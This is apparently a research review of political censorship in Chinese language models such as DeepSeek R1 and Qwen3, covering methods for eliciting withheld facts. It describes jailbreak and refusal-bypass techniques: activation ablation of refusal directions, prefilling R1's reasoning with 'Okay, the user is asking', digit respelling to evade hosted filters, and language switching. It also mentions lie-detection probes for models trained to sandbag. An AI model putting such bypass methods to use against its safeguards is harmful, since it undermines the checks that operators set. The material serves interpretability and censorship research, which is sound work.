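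| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41 | 92 | 87 | 31 | 2 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 40 | 80 | 67 | 32 | 7 | 20 |

In ordinary use, R1-0528 stated about a quarter of the facts, though it refused only 16% of the time. With 16 harmless questions and answers before the sensitive question, it stated 92% of the facts. R1's traces often included references to the user's wide range of factual questions, which seemed to make the model more likely to answer the sensitive one.

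Text completion worked much better than few-shot prompting on Qwen3.5, although the researchers write that the two techniques performed very similarly on the larger models. Qwen3.5's average rating for accuracy and completeness was 27 with ordinary questions, 50 with few-shot examples and 76 with text completion. Someone who had tried only few-shot prompting might have wrongly concluded that the model didn't know facts it could state with text completion.

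### Having the model judge its own answer

A censored model might also reveal withheld knowledge by judging its own answer false. Casademunt and colleagues tested this in two ways. For "classification", they showed the model its answer as if another model had written it and asked whether the answer was accurate, unbiased and not evasive. For "confession", they asked the model, after it answered, whether its answer had contained inaccurate or biased statements.

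They compared both with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. They trained it on 306 pairs of short texts. Both texts in a pair contained the same statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, but the first followed an instruction to be accurate and the second an instruction to give false information. Once the probe could tell the two instructions apart, they applied it to answers about China.

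The table shows the percentages of untruthful and of truthful answers that each method flagged as deceptive. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of untruthful answers flagged and the share of truthful answers not flagged, so guessing at random would score about 50%.

| Method | 32B: untruthful flagged | 32B: truthful flagged | 32B: balanced accuracy | 8B: untruthful flagged | 8B: truthful flagged | 8B: balanced accuracy |
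|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 90 | 6 | 92 | 99 | 6 | 96 |
| Classification | 81 | 8 | 86 | 96 | 29 | 83 |
| Confession | 78 | 27 | 75 | 20 | 52 | 34 |
| Probe | 86 | 43 | 71 | 69 | 3 | 83 |

Classification worked well on Qwen3-32B, which came within six points of GPT-4.1-mini. How well confession worked depended on the model. The 8B model admitted fault more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. Honesty fine-tuning slightly improved classification on the 8B model but made it worse on the 32B model.

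All but one of the percentages the researchers report for the 8B model's truthful answers are multiples of 1/31, which suggests that only 31 of its answers counted as truthful. Qwen3-32B's result is good, but it comes from a set with many untruthful answers. If only one answer in ten were untruthful, about half of the answers the model flagged as untruthful would be truthful.

A correct verdict doesn't necessarily show that the model knows the facts. The classification prompt mentions a tendency to lie and asks about bias and evasion, and an answer full of official slogans looks biased even to a reader who has never heard of the event. An answer could also count as "untruthful" for leaving out most of the facts, even if it contained no false statement. A tester could check whether the model knows the facts by mixing in true answers written in official language and false ones written in a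 neutral tone. If the model still separates true from false, it must be using the facts.

The probe is weaker evidence than its score on the 8B model suggests. The researchers set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers, but on Qwen3-32B it flagged 43% of the truthful answers about China. On answers to the ten tuning questions, its AUROC was about 0.55 for both models. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen untruthful answer a higher score than a randomly chosen truthful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each training pair contained the same statement under two different instructions, so the probe may have learned to detect an instruction to lie rather than a falsehood.

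### Hidden knowledge or good guesses

Casademunt and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge they withhold. Their main argument is that none of the techniques used information about the sensitive subjects, so the facts must have come from the weights. This is convincing for specific facts that a model is unlikely to guess, such as that Charter 77 inspired Charter 08.

Other reference facts are much easier to guess. One question is why a 2019 incident in the Hong Kong metro became a focus of "rumors and distrust". The reference facts include that videos of it spread on social media and that the lack of a transparent investigation deepened public suspicion. A model could write both even if its training data never mentioned the incident.

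Pooling makes guessing more rewarding. Suppose a model mentions a fact by guesswork in one reply out of ten, on average, and never contradicts it. The chance that the fact appears at least once in ten replies, and so counts as recovered, is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

The text-completion prompt also hints at what kind of answer to give. It presents a refusal as the Communist Party's approved answer and calls for a more objective one, so a model could guess by writing typical criticism of the Chinese government.

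But guessing can't account for all of the gains. In the fine-tuned 8B model, the share of facts found in a single reply, which doesn't benefit from pooling, also rose from 14% to 52%. To estimate how much is guesswork, a tester could add questions about invented incidents, with the kinds of "facts" typical of such events. If the model "recovers" 20% of those, a similar share of its real results may be guesses. Scoring names, dates and places separately from general claims would also help.

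The reference list is biased toward GPT-4.1-mini because it came from that model. Its pooled score of 98% was therefore close to guaranteed and doesn't show how much a well-informed model would state. A Chinese model gets no credit for true facts that aren't on the list. If GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini share a mistake, a model that gets the point right is marked as contradicting a fact. Checking a sample of the list against books or news archives would show how often this happens.

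The selection of questions further limits the conclusion. In the first round of scoring, a false answer got 0, a refusal 50 and an accurate answer 100, and questions with lower averages were more likely to enter the test. A question that Qwen3-32B always refused averaged 50, while one that it answered falsely three times and accurately twice averaged 40. Casademunt and colleagues say they preferred questions with a mixture of lies and truthful answers to questions that always drew a refusal. But a question with five false answers averaged 0 and ranked ahead of both, and a model that doesn't know the answer would also be expected to answer falsely every time. The test therefore provides little evidence about subjects the model always refuses, and it may include some that Qwen never learned.

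GPT-5.2's instructions also specified the best-known aspects of each subject. Facts about Tiananmen Square or Liu Xiaobo appear in many English texts that a Chinese developer might use for pre-training. R1's 92% may not apply to a local protest that was recorded only in a few Chinese posts, since deleted.

The researchers ran the techniques on the two smaller Qwen models with reasoning switched off. The 8B model never learned to answer without reasoning and wrote a trace even when the software inserted the closing tag, which may be why prefilling helped it so little. This matters less for the larger models, because they reasoned normally in the few-shot test.

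When no technique recovers a fact, it remains unclear whether the model knows it. After fine-tuning, the 8B model still contradicted 20% of the reference facts and never mentioned another 7%. It may not have known these facts, or a better technique might have recovered them.

### What censored training text leaves behind

There is good reason to expect some real gaps in what the models know. Pan and Xu point out that decades of censorship have removed much of what Chinese internet users wrote about protests and other collective action, so a model trained on the remaining text may know little about them. They doubt that this explains most of the difference between Chinese and American models, because refusal rates varied less between languages than between the two groups of models. Their argument is reasonable for refusals but weaker for false answers, which ignorance is more likely to produce.

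Training on text that survived censorship can also slant a model that has the facts. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) call this censorship bias in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*. They searched Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages that many developers use for training, for 326 websites that follow Chinese information controls, including government sites and state media. They found content from 325, although this doesn't show how much of the collection comes from those sites.

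To test for censorship bias, Ahmed and colleagues asked popular chatbots identically worded questions in simplified characters, which mainland China uses, and traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong. In simplified characters, ChatGPT described the Uyghurs' festivals, music and farming and mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people. In traditional characters, it described camps, surveillance and genocide. The researchers found evidence of censorship bias in every model they tested.

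The comparison shows that ChatGPT had the information missing from its first answer, because the same model gave it when the question was asked in different characters. Asking again in another script or language is therefore an easy way to test for hidden knowledge without access to the weights. The comparison can't show which answer is closer to the truth, since writers in Taiwan have political views too.

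*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026) provides stronger evidence that training text causes such differences. Waight, Yang and colleagues compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training collection, with state-scripted news articles and text from a Communist Party study app. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. According to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page accompanying the paper, this is about 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the match rate reached 24%.

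The researchers then continued the pre-training of Meta's Llama-2-13b on state-coordinated news. After only 6,400 documents, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The effect spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026), an article for *Fortune*, reports that after 64,000 documents the retrained model called China democratic and cited the Party's idea of "people's democracy", while the original model called it an autocracy. Llama had no censorship training from a Chinese developer, so the new text alone changed the answer. This doesn't mean that the model had lost the facts behind its first answer.

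Commercial American models show a similar pattern, though the evidence is correlational. In a blind comparison, nine people rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than the English one in 75.3% of cases. Waight and colleagues also tested 37 countries that each have a dominant language. Where the press was less free, answers in the country's language tended to favour the government more than English answers did. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

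Someone who finds a slanted answer in Qwen or R1 therefore can't assume that post-training caused it. The reference model, GPT-4.1-mini, might also have produced a different list of facts if Casademunt and colleagues had questioned it in Chinese, so collecting reference facts in several languages is safer.

American models can also be reluctant to criticise foreign governments. Osmonbekov reports that Meta's Oversight Board asked ten commercial models, including at least one from DeepSeek, to write political criticism. The models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about freer ones. Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but none of those about Donald Trump. Such refusals concern what a model is willing to write, so they can't be used to tell whether it knows what Xi's critics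 object to.

### Testing recognition instead of recall

All these methods depend on what the model writes. A newer approach looks in the model's activations for signs that it recognises the right answer. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts this approach from a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger physical reaction to the true one.

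The method, called Probe of Internal Recognition or PIR, uses multiple-choice questions. The software records the model's activation at the last token of each option. It starts with questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, and calculates a direction:

w = average over these questions of (x_correct − average of x_wrong)

Here *x_correct* is the activation for the right option and *x_wrong* the activation for a wrong one. For a new question, the software gives each option *j* the score

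r_j = x_j · w

The score is larger the further the activation points along *w*. The option with the highest score is the one the model "recognises", even if it gives a different answer. Ten known questions were enough to find a usable direction in Google's gemma-2-9b.

Dingeto told eight models from five families, including Qwen and Llama, to give wrong answers to questions they could answer. PIR still identified the right option in 70–87% of cases, compared with 28–40% on questions whose answers the models didn't know. Chance is 25%. On models that other researchers had trained to hide their abilities, the rates were 90% and 93%.

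Recognition did fall after unlearning, a type of training meant to make a model forget a subject. In gemma-2-9b, it fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions whose answers the model had never known. In Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 85% to 36% with one unlearning method and 38% with another. In a third model, Zephyr, it fell only partway, to 46% and 51%.

A censorship tester needs this distinction, but Dingeto didn't test political censorship, and applying his method there raises a problem. He could establish what a model knew by asking it under conditions in which it answered honestly. For a censored subject, there may be no such conditions, and the tester doesn't yet know whether the model knows the answer. The tester would have to calculate the direction from harmless questions and hope that it also works on censored ones. Some evidence supports this approach, because a direction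 calculated from one set of questions worked almost as well on others, even when the subject changed from hazardous science to general knowledge.

PIR finds the option the model treats as correct, which for a political question could be the official version if that dominated the training text. A question about the date of an arrest or the name of a document is less prone to this problem than one about whether a crackdown was justified. The wrong options have to be as plausible as the right one, or the model may pick the right one just because it fits the question best. Questions about invented events would give a baseline for guessing.

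If PIR picks the true option far more often than this baseline, the model probably has the knowledge, even if every attempt to make it state the fact has failed. A low score is harder to interpret. PIR can't distinguish knowledge that training erased from knowledge the model never had, and Dingeto showed that a model can learn to defeat the test while keeping its abilities. The direction may also not work on political questions. To check, the tester can run PIR on political questions the model answers freely, such as those about the 1980 killings in Gwangju. If PIR works on those but fails on Tiananmen Square, missing knowledge is the more likely explanation.

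## Locating the suppression inside the network

A model that has learned the facts but doesn't state them might be failing to connect the question with what it learned, or it might recognize the subject and then switch to a refusal or an official statement. In the second case, intervening on the switch could get the model to state the facts.

Qiu and colleagues found that R1's reasoning traces often contained words from the topic that its answers left out, which suggests diversion. But the text can't show which part of the network diverted the answers. Gregory Frank looked for that part in two studies published in March and April 2026.

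### Layers, heads and directions

Each layer of a language model reads every token's activation and adds to it through two kinds of component, attention heads and MLPs. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, for example from "Tiananmen" to the end of the question, where the answer begins. MLPs work on each token separately. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,152 heads. Because each component's contribution is added separately, a researcher can remove or replace one and see what changes.

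In the first study, Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, examined nine open-weight models from five developers. To find a political-sensitivity direction, he had a model read political questions and control questions, then subtracted one average activation from the other:

v = (average h_political − average h_control) / length of that difference

Here *h* is the activation at a chosen layer. Dividing by the length leaves only the direction. The original version used 24 political and 24 control prompts.

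Frank describes censorship in three stages: the model detects the subject, "routes" it to a policy such as refusing, and generates the reply. He presents this as a framework that fits the results, not as something he observed directly.

### Why a perfect probe score proves little

Probes trained on these activations separated political prompts from controls with 100% accuracy. But probes that separated food from technology also reached 100%, and so did probes trained on shuffled labels.

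An activation in Qwen3-8B contains 4,096 numbers, so 48 prompts give 48 points in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A flat boundary can split *n* points into any two groups if *n* is at most one more than the number of dimensions, barring unusual alignments among the points. A perfect score on the training prompts is therefore almost guaranteed, whatever the labels mean.

A better test is to train the probe on all the political categories except one and see whether it recognises the one left out. Frank's probes scored between 87.5% and 100% on this test. The signal appeared at about layer 3 and had settled by layer 12. The models therefore represent something the censored subjects have in common.

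That common element could simply be China. The examples printed in the follow-up study pair "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" with the same question about the Berlin Wall, and a question about whether Xi Jinping is a dictator with one about Vladimir Putin. A probe that detected only China would pass the held-out test on such pairs. In a small set of 17 prompts, though, the probe scored the same keyword differently depending on the framing, so it seems to respond to more than names. A proper check would add harmless questions about China to the controls.

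Detection also doesn't determine what the model does next. GLM-Z1, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English, but when asked in Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. Its English answers show that it didn't refuse because it lacked the knowledge.

Frank's main example of detection without diversion is Yi-1.5-9B, an older Chinese model. Probes detected political content in it, but it refused none of the English political prompts and only 6.2% of the Chinese ones. He concludes that Yi's developer never trained it to act on the detection. However, this conclusion relies on refusals, which Frank himself argues miss most censorship. He scored nine other models for slanted answers, but not Yi, so it may have censored political content in a way he didn't measure.

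### What happens when the direction is removed

To find out whether a direction affects the answers, a researcher can remove it while the model writes. The usual operation is

h′ = h − α (h · v) v

where *h · v* is the size of the activation's component along the direction. At a strength *α* of 1, the operation removes that component exactly. At 2, it reverses it.

Frank reports that removing the political direction ended refusals in all four models he tested and produced accurate answers in three: GLM-4-9B, a DeepSeek-R1 model and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, an American model he had included for comparison. The DeepSeek model must be a smaller distilled version, because its activations have 3,584 numbers per token, half as many as the full R1's.

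These models hardly refused to begin with. Out of 48 replies each, GLM refused five, Phi three and DeepSeek two. Human raters coded a pooled sample of replies, 32 for each condition. Converted from percentages to counts, the results are:

| Rating | No change | Political direction removed | Safety direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Evasive | 6 | 4 | 5 |
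| Made up | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Removing the political direction added two accurate answers. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 80% of the time. Removing the safety direction, which comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, gave slightly more answers that were at least partly factual. The study's claim that the operation "restores accurate factual output" is therefore too strong. These models already answered many of the questions accurately and continued to do so.

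Frank also removed sentiment, formality and random directions, at six layers each, to check that the effect was specific to politics. DeepSeek had refused only two prompts, and one of these controls changed that count by two. In Phi, removing a sentiment direction raised refusals from three to seven. The controls are more convincing in Qwen3-8B, which refused 17 of 72 prompts, because none of them changed that count by more than two.

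### Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen

The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but made things up. It described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, a brief period in the 1950s when Mao invited criticism. Of 96 replies, 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date, 14% lost the subject, 19% were incoherent and about 1% were accurate. The study reports a wrong event or date in 72% of replies, but those two categories add up to 59%, so the higher figure seems to include the replies that lost the subject.

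Frank's explanation is that the direction in Qwen entangles knowledge of the event with the signal to censor it, so removing one removes the other. GLM, DeepSeek and Phi supposedly keep the two separate.

The strength of the intervention is another possible explanation. In a later rerun on Qwen3-8B, Frank used values of *α* from 2 to 8. If *α* multiplies the component as in the formula above, these values reversed the component instead of just removing it. The direction runs from the control questions to the political ones, so reversing the component would push the activation past the controls. If the controls were about events in other countries, as in the printed examples, a reply about Pearl Harbor would be less surprising.

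Other results for Qwen3-8B also suggest that the method is to blame. Jiralerspong and Bricken got the model to describe the 1989 crackdown by subtracting their Party alignment feature. In Frank's follow-up, subtracting a fixed amount of the political direction produced mostly direct factual answers, as labeled by other language models. The facts were therefore still accessible. A tester who gets a confident but false answer after an intervention should try lower strengths and another direction before concluding that the model lacks the knowledge.

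The rerun was meant to fix an overlap in the original experiment, which used four of the eight Tiananmen prompts both to choose the intervention's strength and to measure its effect. Frank separated the two sets and reports that the problem is resolved. But the ten evaluation prompts drew no refusals even without the intervention, so they couldn't show that it removed any.

The choice of prompts also made a large difference. A direction calculated from Tiananmen questions alone cut refusals on that subject from about 100% to zero. One calculated from eight subjects reduced refusals on the broader set by only four or five percentage points, from 23.6%. A probe may therefore find a general signal for sensitive Chinese subjects that does not cause most of the refusals.

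### Political and safety directions

If a model used one mechanism to refuse both political questions and dangerous requests, weakening its censorship would probably weaken its safety training too. Frank compared the political and safety directions using their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. He estimated the safety direction from 120 pairs of prompts.

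In Qwen3-8B, the DeepSeek model, Phi and Yi, the cosine stayed close to zero through nearly all of the network, and the 95% confidence intervals Frank reports include zero. GLM was the exception, with a cosine of 0.93 in the early layers that fell to about zero in the late ones. But when Frank recalculated the political direction from questions on more subjects, the early value dropped to 0.16, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.30. GLM may therefore reuse part of its safety mechanism for a few narrow political subjects, or the first set of prompts may have produced a misleading direction.

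GLM's political direction was also unstable. When Frank resampled the prompts, the new directions had a cosine of only 0.55 to 0.80 with the original, compared with above 0.95 in Qwen3-8B from layer 12 onwards. An earlier comparison with only eight safety pairs had misled him, giving Yi a cosine of 0.83 instead of 0.06 and hiding GLM's early overlap. He now recommends at least 60 to 90 safety pairs for such comparisons, but his political directions come from only 24 prompts of each kind.

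Two separate directions can feed into the same later step, so a cosine near zero doesn't prove that the mechanisms are independent. Frank suspects that they overlap in Qwen3-8B because, he says, removing its safety direction also removed political censorship. His ratings don't support that claim well. With the safety direction removed, 35% of the replies were still refusals, 23% were evasive and none were fully accurate. Either way, anyone who intervenes on a political direction should measure refusals of dangerous requests before and after.

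Frank also tried using Qwen3-8B's political direction in GLM-4-9B. The two models' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.004, and using Qwen's direction in GLM only reduced refusals from five to four out of 48. He takes this as evidence that each developer's training creates its own routing, but the same result would be expected even if both models worked in the same way. The positions in an activation have no fixed meaning, so the twelfth number in Qwen's activation doesn't correspond to the twelfth in GLM's. To test whether the mechanisms match, one would first have to learn a translation between the two spaces, as a crosscoder does. For a tester, the result shows only that each model needs its own direction.

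### Tracing a circuit in Qwen3-8B

A direction shows what information is present at a layer, but not which components use it. Frank (2026) looked for those components in the follow-up study, *How Alignment Routes*, using 120 pairs of questions, eight for each of 15 subjects. He describes a chain in Qwen3-8B that starts with a detection signal at layers 15 and 16. An attention head in layer 17 reads the signal and acts as a gate, and heads in layers 22 and 23 amplify the push towards refusal.

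The evidence for the first link is the best in either study because it comes from replies the model wrote. As Frank subtracted more of the political direction at the detection layer, refusals on the eight Tiananmen questions fell steadily from eight to none. When he added the direction to the matched questions about other countries, the model began refusing some of them. At the highest strength, it refused 75% of the questions matched to internal Party politics and to Xinjiang, but none of those matched to Hong Kong or Falun Gong. Adjusting the direction can therefore remove or create refusals, although eight questions per subject is a small sample. Language models judged the replies, and a human audit estimated that their refusal labels were about 97% accurate for Qwen overall, but it didn't check each strength separately.

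The gate was harder to find. A common way to search for important components is to measure how much each one directly raises the scores of refusal words in the output. By that measure, the gate head contributes less than 1% and ranks around 300th of the 1,152 heads. Frank found it by swapping activity between paired questions. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes a short answer to the control question, such as the one about the Berlin Wall.
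2. Frank measures how improbable that same answer is after the control question and after the Tiananmen question. It is normally more improbable after the second, and the difference is the gap.
3. He reruns the Tiananmen question with one head's activity copied from the Berlin Wall run. The amount by which the answer becomes more probable is the head's "necessity".
4. He makes the opposite swap in the Berlin Wall run. The amount by which the answer becomes less probable is the head's "sufficiency".

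A gate should show both necessity and sufficiency, while an amplifier should show necessity but little sufficiency. Frank tested ten heads, and head 17 in layer 17 had the strongest combined result. He randomly flipped the signs of the measurements 10,000 times to estimate how often chance would produce a result this strong, and none of the flipped versions matched it.

The effect is real but small: replacing the gate's activity closed only 1.1% of the gap. It is also unclear what the gap measures. Even an uncensored model would assign a low probability to an answer about the Berlin Wall after a question about Tiananmen, because the answer doesn't match the question, so a head that merely carried the name of the event could look like a gate. Only nine of the 120 political questions drew a refusal without any intervention, eight of them about Tiananmen, so for most pairs there was no refusal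 to trigger. Repeating the swaps with pairs of events outside China, such as the Berlin Wall and Gwangju, would show whether this head does something specific to censorship.

To test whether the gate drives the amplifiers, Frank switched the gate off and measured how much six later heads still pushed towards refusal words. Five pushed less and one pushed more. In a smaller test on 20 pairs, switching off the gate weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average. Switching off each of ten random heads at a similar depth weakened them by 3.9% on average and 7.7% at most. An ordinary head would have the largest effect of the eleven about 9% of the time, so this comparison supports the link but doesn't settle it.

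Part of the signal also passes through the MLPs, which account for about 23% of the direct push towards refusal on the varied questions and about 61% when the questions concentrate on one subject. On one internal measure, swapping the activity of the most important MLP layers had a larger effect than swapping the gate's activity. Frank didn't break these layers down further, so a large part of the mechanism remains unexplained.

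None of these tests shows that switching off the gate head makes Qwen3-8B answer a question it would otherwise refuse. The closest evidence is Frank's test of how Phi-4-mini refuses harmful requests. Intervening on its gate head alone left 32 of 33 refusals in place, while intervening on ten heads across several layers left eight. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, even intervening on a group of heads changed only one of 30 refusals. Refusal seems to depend on many components working together, and the word "gate" overstates a single head's control.

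### Other models and newer versions

Only Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B received the full analysis, and Qwen is the only one of the three from a Chinese developer. Frank screened nine other models, from Llama-3.2-3B to Qwen2.5-72B, for heads that might play a similar role, but didn't switch those heads off to look for effects on later heads or check whether the replies changed. The candidates were in very different places. In Qwen3-32B, the candidate is in layer 56, near the end of the network, while in Qwen3-8B the head is about halfway through. The candidate in Llama-3.2-3B moved from layer 13 to layer 27 when Frank increased the number of pairs from 16 to 120. A tester can't assume that a head number from one model applies to another, even within the same family.

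The circuit also concerns refusal, which newer Qwen models rarely use. In the first study, Qwen2.5-7B refused one of 16 sensitive questions in Chinese, Qwen3-8B refused four, and two small Qwen3.5 models refused none. However, the judge considered two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers, both short censorship scripts, close to refusals. The average slant of the answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose across these generations from 4.33 to 4.83 and then to 5.

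The exact slant scores are unreliable because Google's Gemini assigned them. In another part of the study, Gemini labelled 43 replies as evasive in the Party's favour, and a human rater agreed on only 14. Even so, Qwen3.5 gave neutral answers to questions about Western countries and very different answers to parallel sensitive questions about China. If Frank is right about the trend, a tester who looks for heads that trigger refusals will miss the more common form of censorship in these models.

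### Replication and related work

Frank is the sole author of both studies. He paid for the second himself and relied on volunteers to rate replies. No other group seems to have published a replication of the Qwen3-8B circuit so far. Frank reports many of his own failed results and corrections, which makes the work easier to judge but also shows how sensitive the findings are to the choice of prompts. He first screened 46 models with eight sensitive Chinese questions and eight parallel Western ones. Kimi K2 appeared to censor the Chinese questions more often, by 88 percentage points. With 32 questions of each kind, that difference shrank to nine points, and Baidu's ERNIE changed from appearing to censor the Western questions more to censoring the Chinese ones more, by 74 points.

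Frank reports that Qwen3-8B's rate of censorship or refusal was 74% on one set of questions, 23.6% on another and 7.5% on the 120 questions used to find the circuit. A mechanism found on one set may therefore explain little of what users encounter on another.

The nearest independent support comes from a general method for finding hidden behaviours, not one aimed at political censorship. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a reference model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on ordinary chat prompts. They then look for prompts on which the two models still differ, since these may trigger behaviour that ordinary prompts don't. They ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference. For Qwen2.5-7B, two groups were relevant to political censorship, and the ranking scored 0.54 on a scale where 1 means that the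 relevant groups come first. A random order would score about 0.16. With a different measure of distance between activations, the ranking scored only 0.30. These results suggest that Qwen2.5 processes sensitive Chinese subjects unusually, but they don't identify a gate or show that the model diverts an answer it could have given.

Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, use an intervention closer to Frank's. They erase information about politics from a model's activations and check whether the model refuses less often. They train the eraser on 150 politically sensitive prompts, from a collection covering several countries, and 150 prompts on other taboo subjects, so it targets politics in general. The method doesn't trace individual attention heads.

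Replicating Frank's circuit result should be feasible, because he has released his code and Qwen3-8B runs on a single GPU. The most useful replication would use a few hundred questions about Tiananmen and other subjects that the model reliably refuses to answer. The researcher would switch off the gate head, then random heads from the same layer instead, and compare how many questions the model answers correctly in each case.

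## Getting answers by changing the prompt

A user can get around much of this censorship by changing the prompt, without changing the weights or knowing which attention heads produce the censorship. About a week after R1's release, people were posting tricks that had made DeepSeek discuss Tiananmen Square. Some of the tricks got past a filter on DeepSeek's servers, while others gave the model a prompt it was less likely to refuse. Most users couldn't tell which had happened, because they were testing DeepSeek's app, where both the filter and the model's training can block an answer.

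### What users tried in early 2025

Running a model locally removes the hosted filter but doesn't change the weights. *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* (Meyer, 2025) reports that the app began typing an answer about the 1989 massacre, then deleted it and suggested talking about something else. An eight-billion-parameter version running on a MacBook answered questions about the massacre, the suppression of the Uyghurs and Xi Jinping. It refused to say whether Xi had done anything bad, though it answered the same question about Donald Trump.

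This is one journalist's trial, and it changed both the model and where it ran, because the laptop version was a distilled model. The blog post *A friend probes the raw political censorship, or lack thereof* has the same problem. Its title refers to DeepSeek R1, but the friend ran a distilled Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, which readily listed censorship, punishment of dissent and abuses against the Uyghurs. The distilled models censored almost none of the English prompts in *R1dacted*, so neither anecdote shows that the full R1 would answer when run locally.

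QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, allows a fairer comparison. Naseh and colleagues gave a downloaded copy all 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored, and it clearly refused only 13, though that count doesn't include slanted answers. They found Alibaba's own web chat with QwQ much stricter but give no figure for it. Running QwQ privately therefore removes most of the refusals.

Running the model on another company's servers also removes only the developer's filter. The blog post recommends Groq, an American hosting service, as an alternative to a home installation. But a report reposted in Kowatek's *No, DeepSeek isn’t uncensored if you run it locally* says TechCrunch found clear censorship when it tried a DeepSeek model on Groq. The report calls this a local run, although Groq's servers are remote. It also cites a *Wired* investigation in which a local version's reasoning included an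 instruction to "avoid mentioning" events such as the Cultural Revolution. Both were quick checks of a few questions.

Changing the language can affect both the filter and the model. The Decoder's *China's race to dominate AI may be hindered by its censorship agenda* reports that Peter Gostev, head of AI at the card company Moonpig, got DeepSeek's public chatbot to discuss Tiananmen Square by mixing in Russian and swapping certain words. He said the chatbot otherwise deleted such messages, so he had probably evaded a filter. Switching between Chinese and English wasn't enough for the German broadcaster DW, which saw the chatbot start to answer and then remove its answer in both languages. Only *R1dacted* measures the effect of language on R1 at any scale. In its translation test, R1 censored nearly all of the prompts in Chinese but far fewer in Farsi, so a less common language sometimes works,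 perhaps partly because the translation blurred the question.

Rephrasing the question drew the most attention. A Reddit user asked DeepSeek about the man who blocked the tanks and told it to replace some letters with digits, such as A with 4. Daily Dot (2025) reports that the chatbot complied, and that another user got it to criticise the Cultural Revolution in the same spelling. Futurism's *I'm Sorry Dave* describes a milder rephrasing, in which users asked about a famous picture of a man with grocery bags in front of tanks and the app began to write about it.

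These anecdotes all come from the hosted chatbot. Its model could evidently write about the massacre, since Meyer and DW both saw it start to do so. An answer full of digits contains few of the words an output filter would search for, and Ablove and colleagues found that respelling also defeated the input filters. A downloaded copy has no such filters, so there is less reason to expect the digits to help.

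Rewording seems to work less well against censorship in the weights. *DeepSeek-R1 & Chinese Censorship* describes attempts to disguise questions about Xinjiang. The model still gave an official statement with no reasoning before it, and part of the statement was in Chinese, in the middle of an English reply. This is one user's experience, but it fits Rager and colleagues' observation that rephrasing gets past refusals less easily on some subjects than on others.

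Another approach is to give the model the source text. Naseh and colleagues tested this on R1 with the 1,965 deleted articles from China Digital Times, which they had GPT-4o translate into English, and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects. They asked R1 to summarise the texts or translate them into another language, and saw no sign of censorship in either task. They conclude that direct questions trigger censorship more than sensitive content does.

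Asking the model to summarize a document is useful to someone who already has one, and it works even for events the model never learned about. It doesn't reveal what the model knows, because the facts come from the user. Naseh and colleagues don't report checking whether the summaries left out the most damaging facts, and they didn't test a direct question with an article attached. A user who wants to ask such a question can first request a summary and compare it with the article.

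### Starting the reasoning for the model

When R1 censors a reply, it usually closes its reasoning trace at once. Adding "Okay, the user is asking" right after the opening think tag makes the text look like the start of R1's ordinary reasoning, so R1 will probably keep reasoning. Once the trace contains the facts, they influence the answer too.

The overall rate of censorship depends on how often the model skips its reasoning:

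P(censored) = c × P(censored | empty trace) + (1 − c) × P(censored | reasoning)

Here *c* is the probability that the trace is empty. Suppose that on a sensitive question R1 leaves the trace empty 95% of the time, and that it censors all of those replies and 2% of the replies with reasoning. The total censorship rate is then about 95%. If an opening phrase reduces *c* to 5%, the total falls to about 7% without any change to the weights.

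Naseh and colleagues tested this on their 10,030 prompts. They chose the phrase "Okay, the user is asking" because R1 often began its reasoning that way on ordinary questions. Their software added an opening think tag and the phrase to the prompt, then checked whether R1 wrote any reasoning. If it didn't, the software added the tag and phrase again and retried, up to a fixed limit.

| Result with the opening phrase | Prompts | Share |
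|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning and an answer | 9,815 | 97.86% |
| Full reasoning, then a refusal or template answer | 202 | 2.01% |
| Refusal without reasoning | 13 | 0.13% |

Two copies of the phrase were enough for most prompts. The 97.86% came after repeated attempts, so a user who inserts the phrase once should expect a lower rate. Extra copies slightly increased the number of replies in which R1 reasoned and then censored its answer.

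R1 might have answered some of these prompts on a second try even without the phrase, since one censored response was enough to include a prompt in the collection. That probably explains little of the effect, because R1 censored nearly all of the same prompts again in Chinese. Rerunning the plain prompts alongside the modified ones would settle the question.

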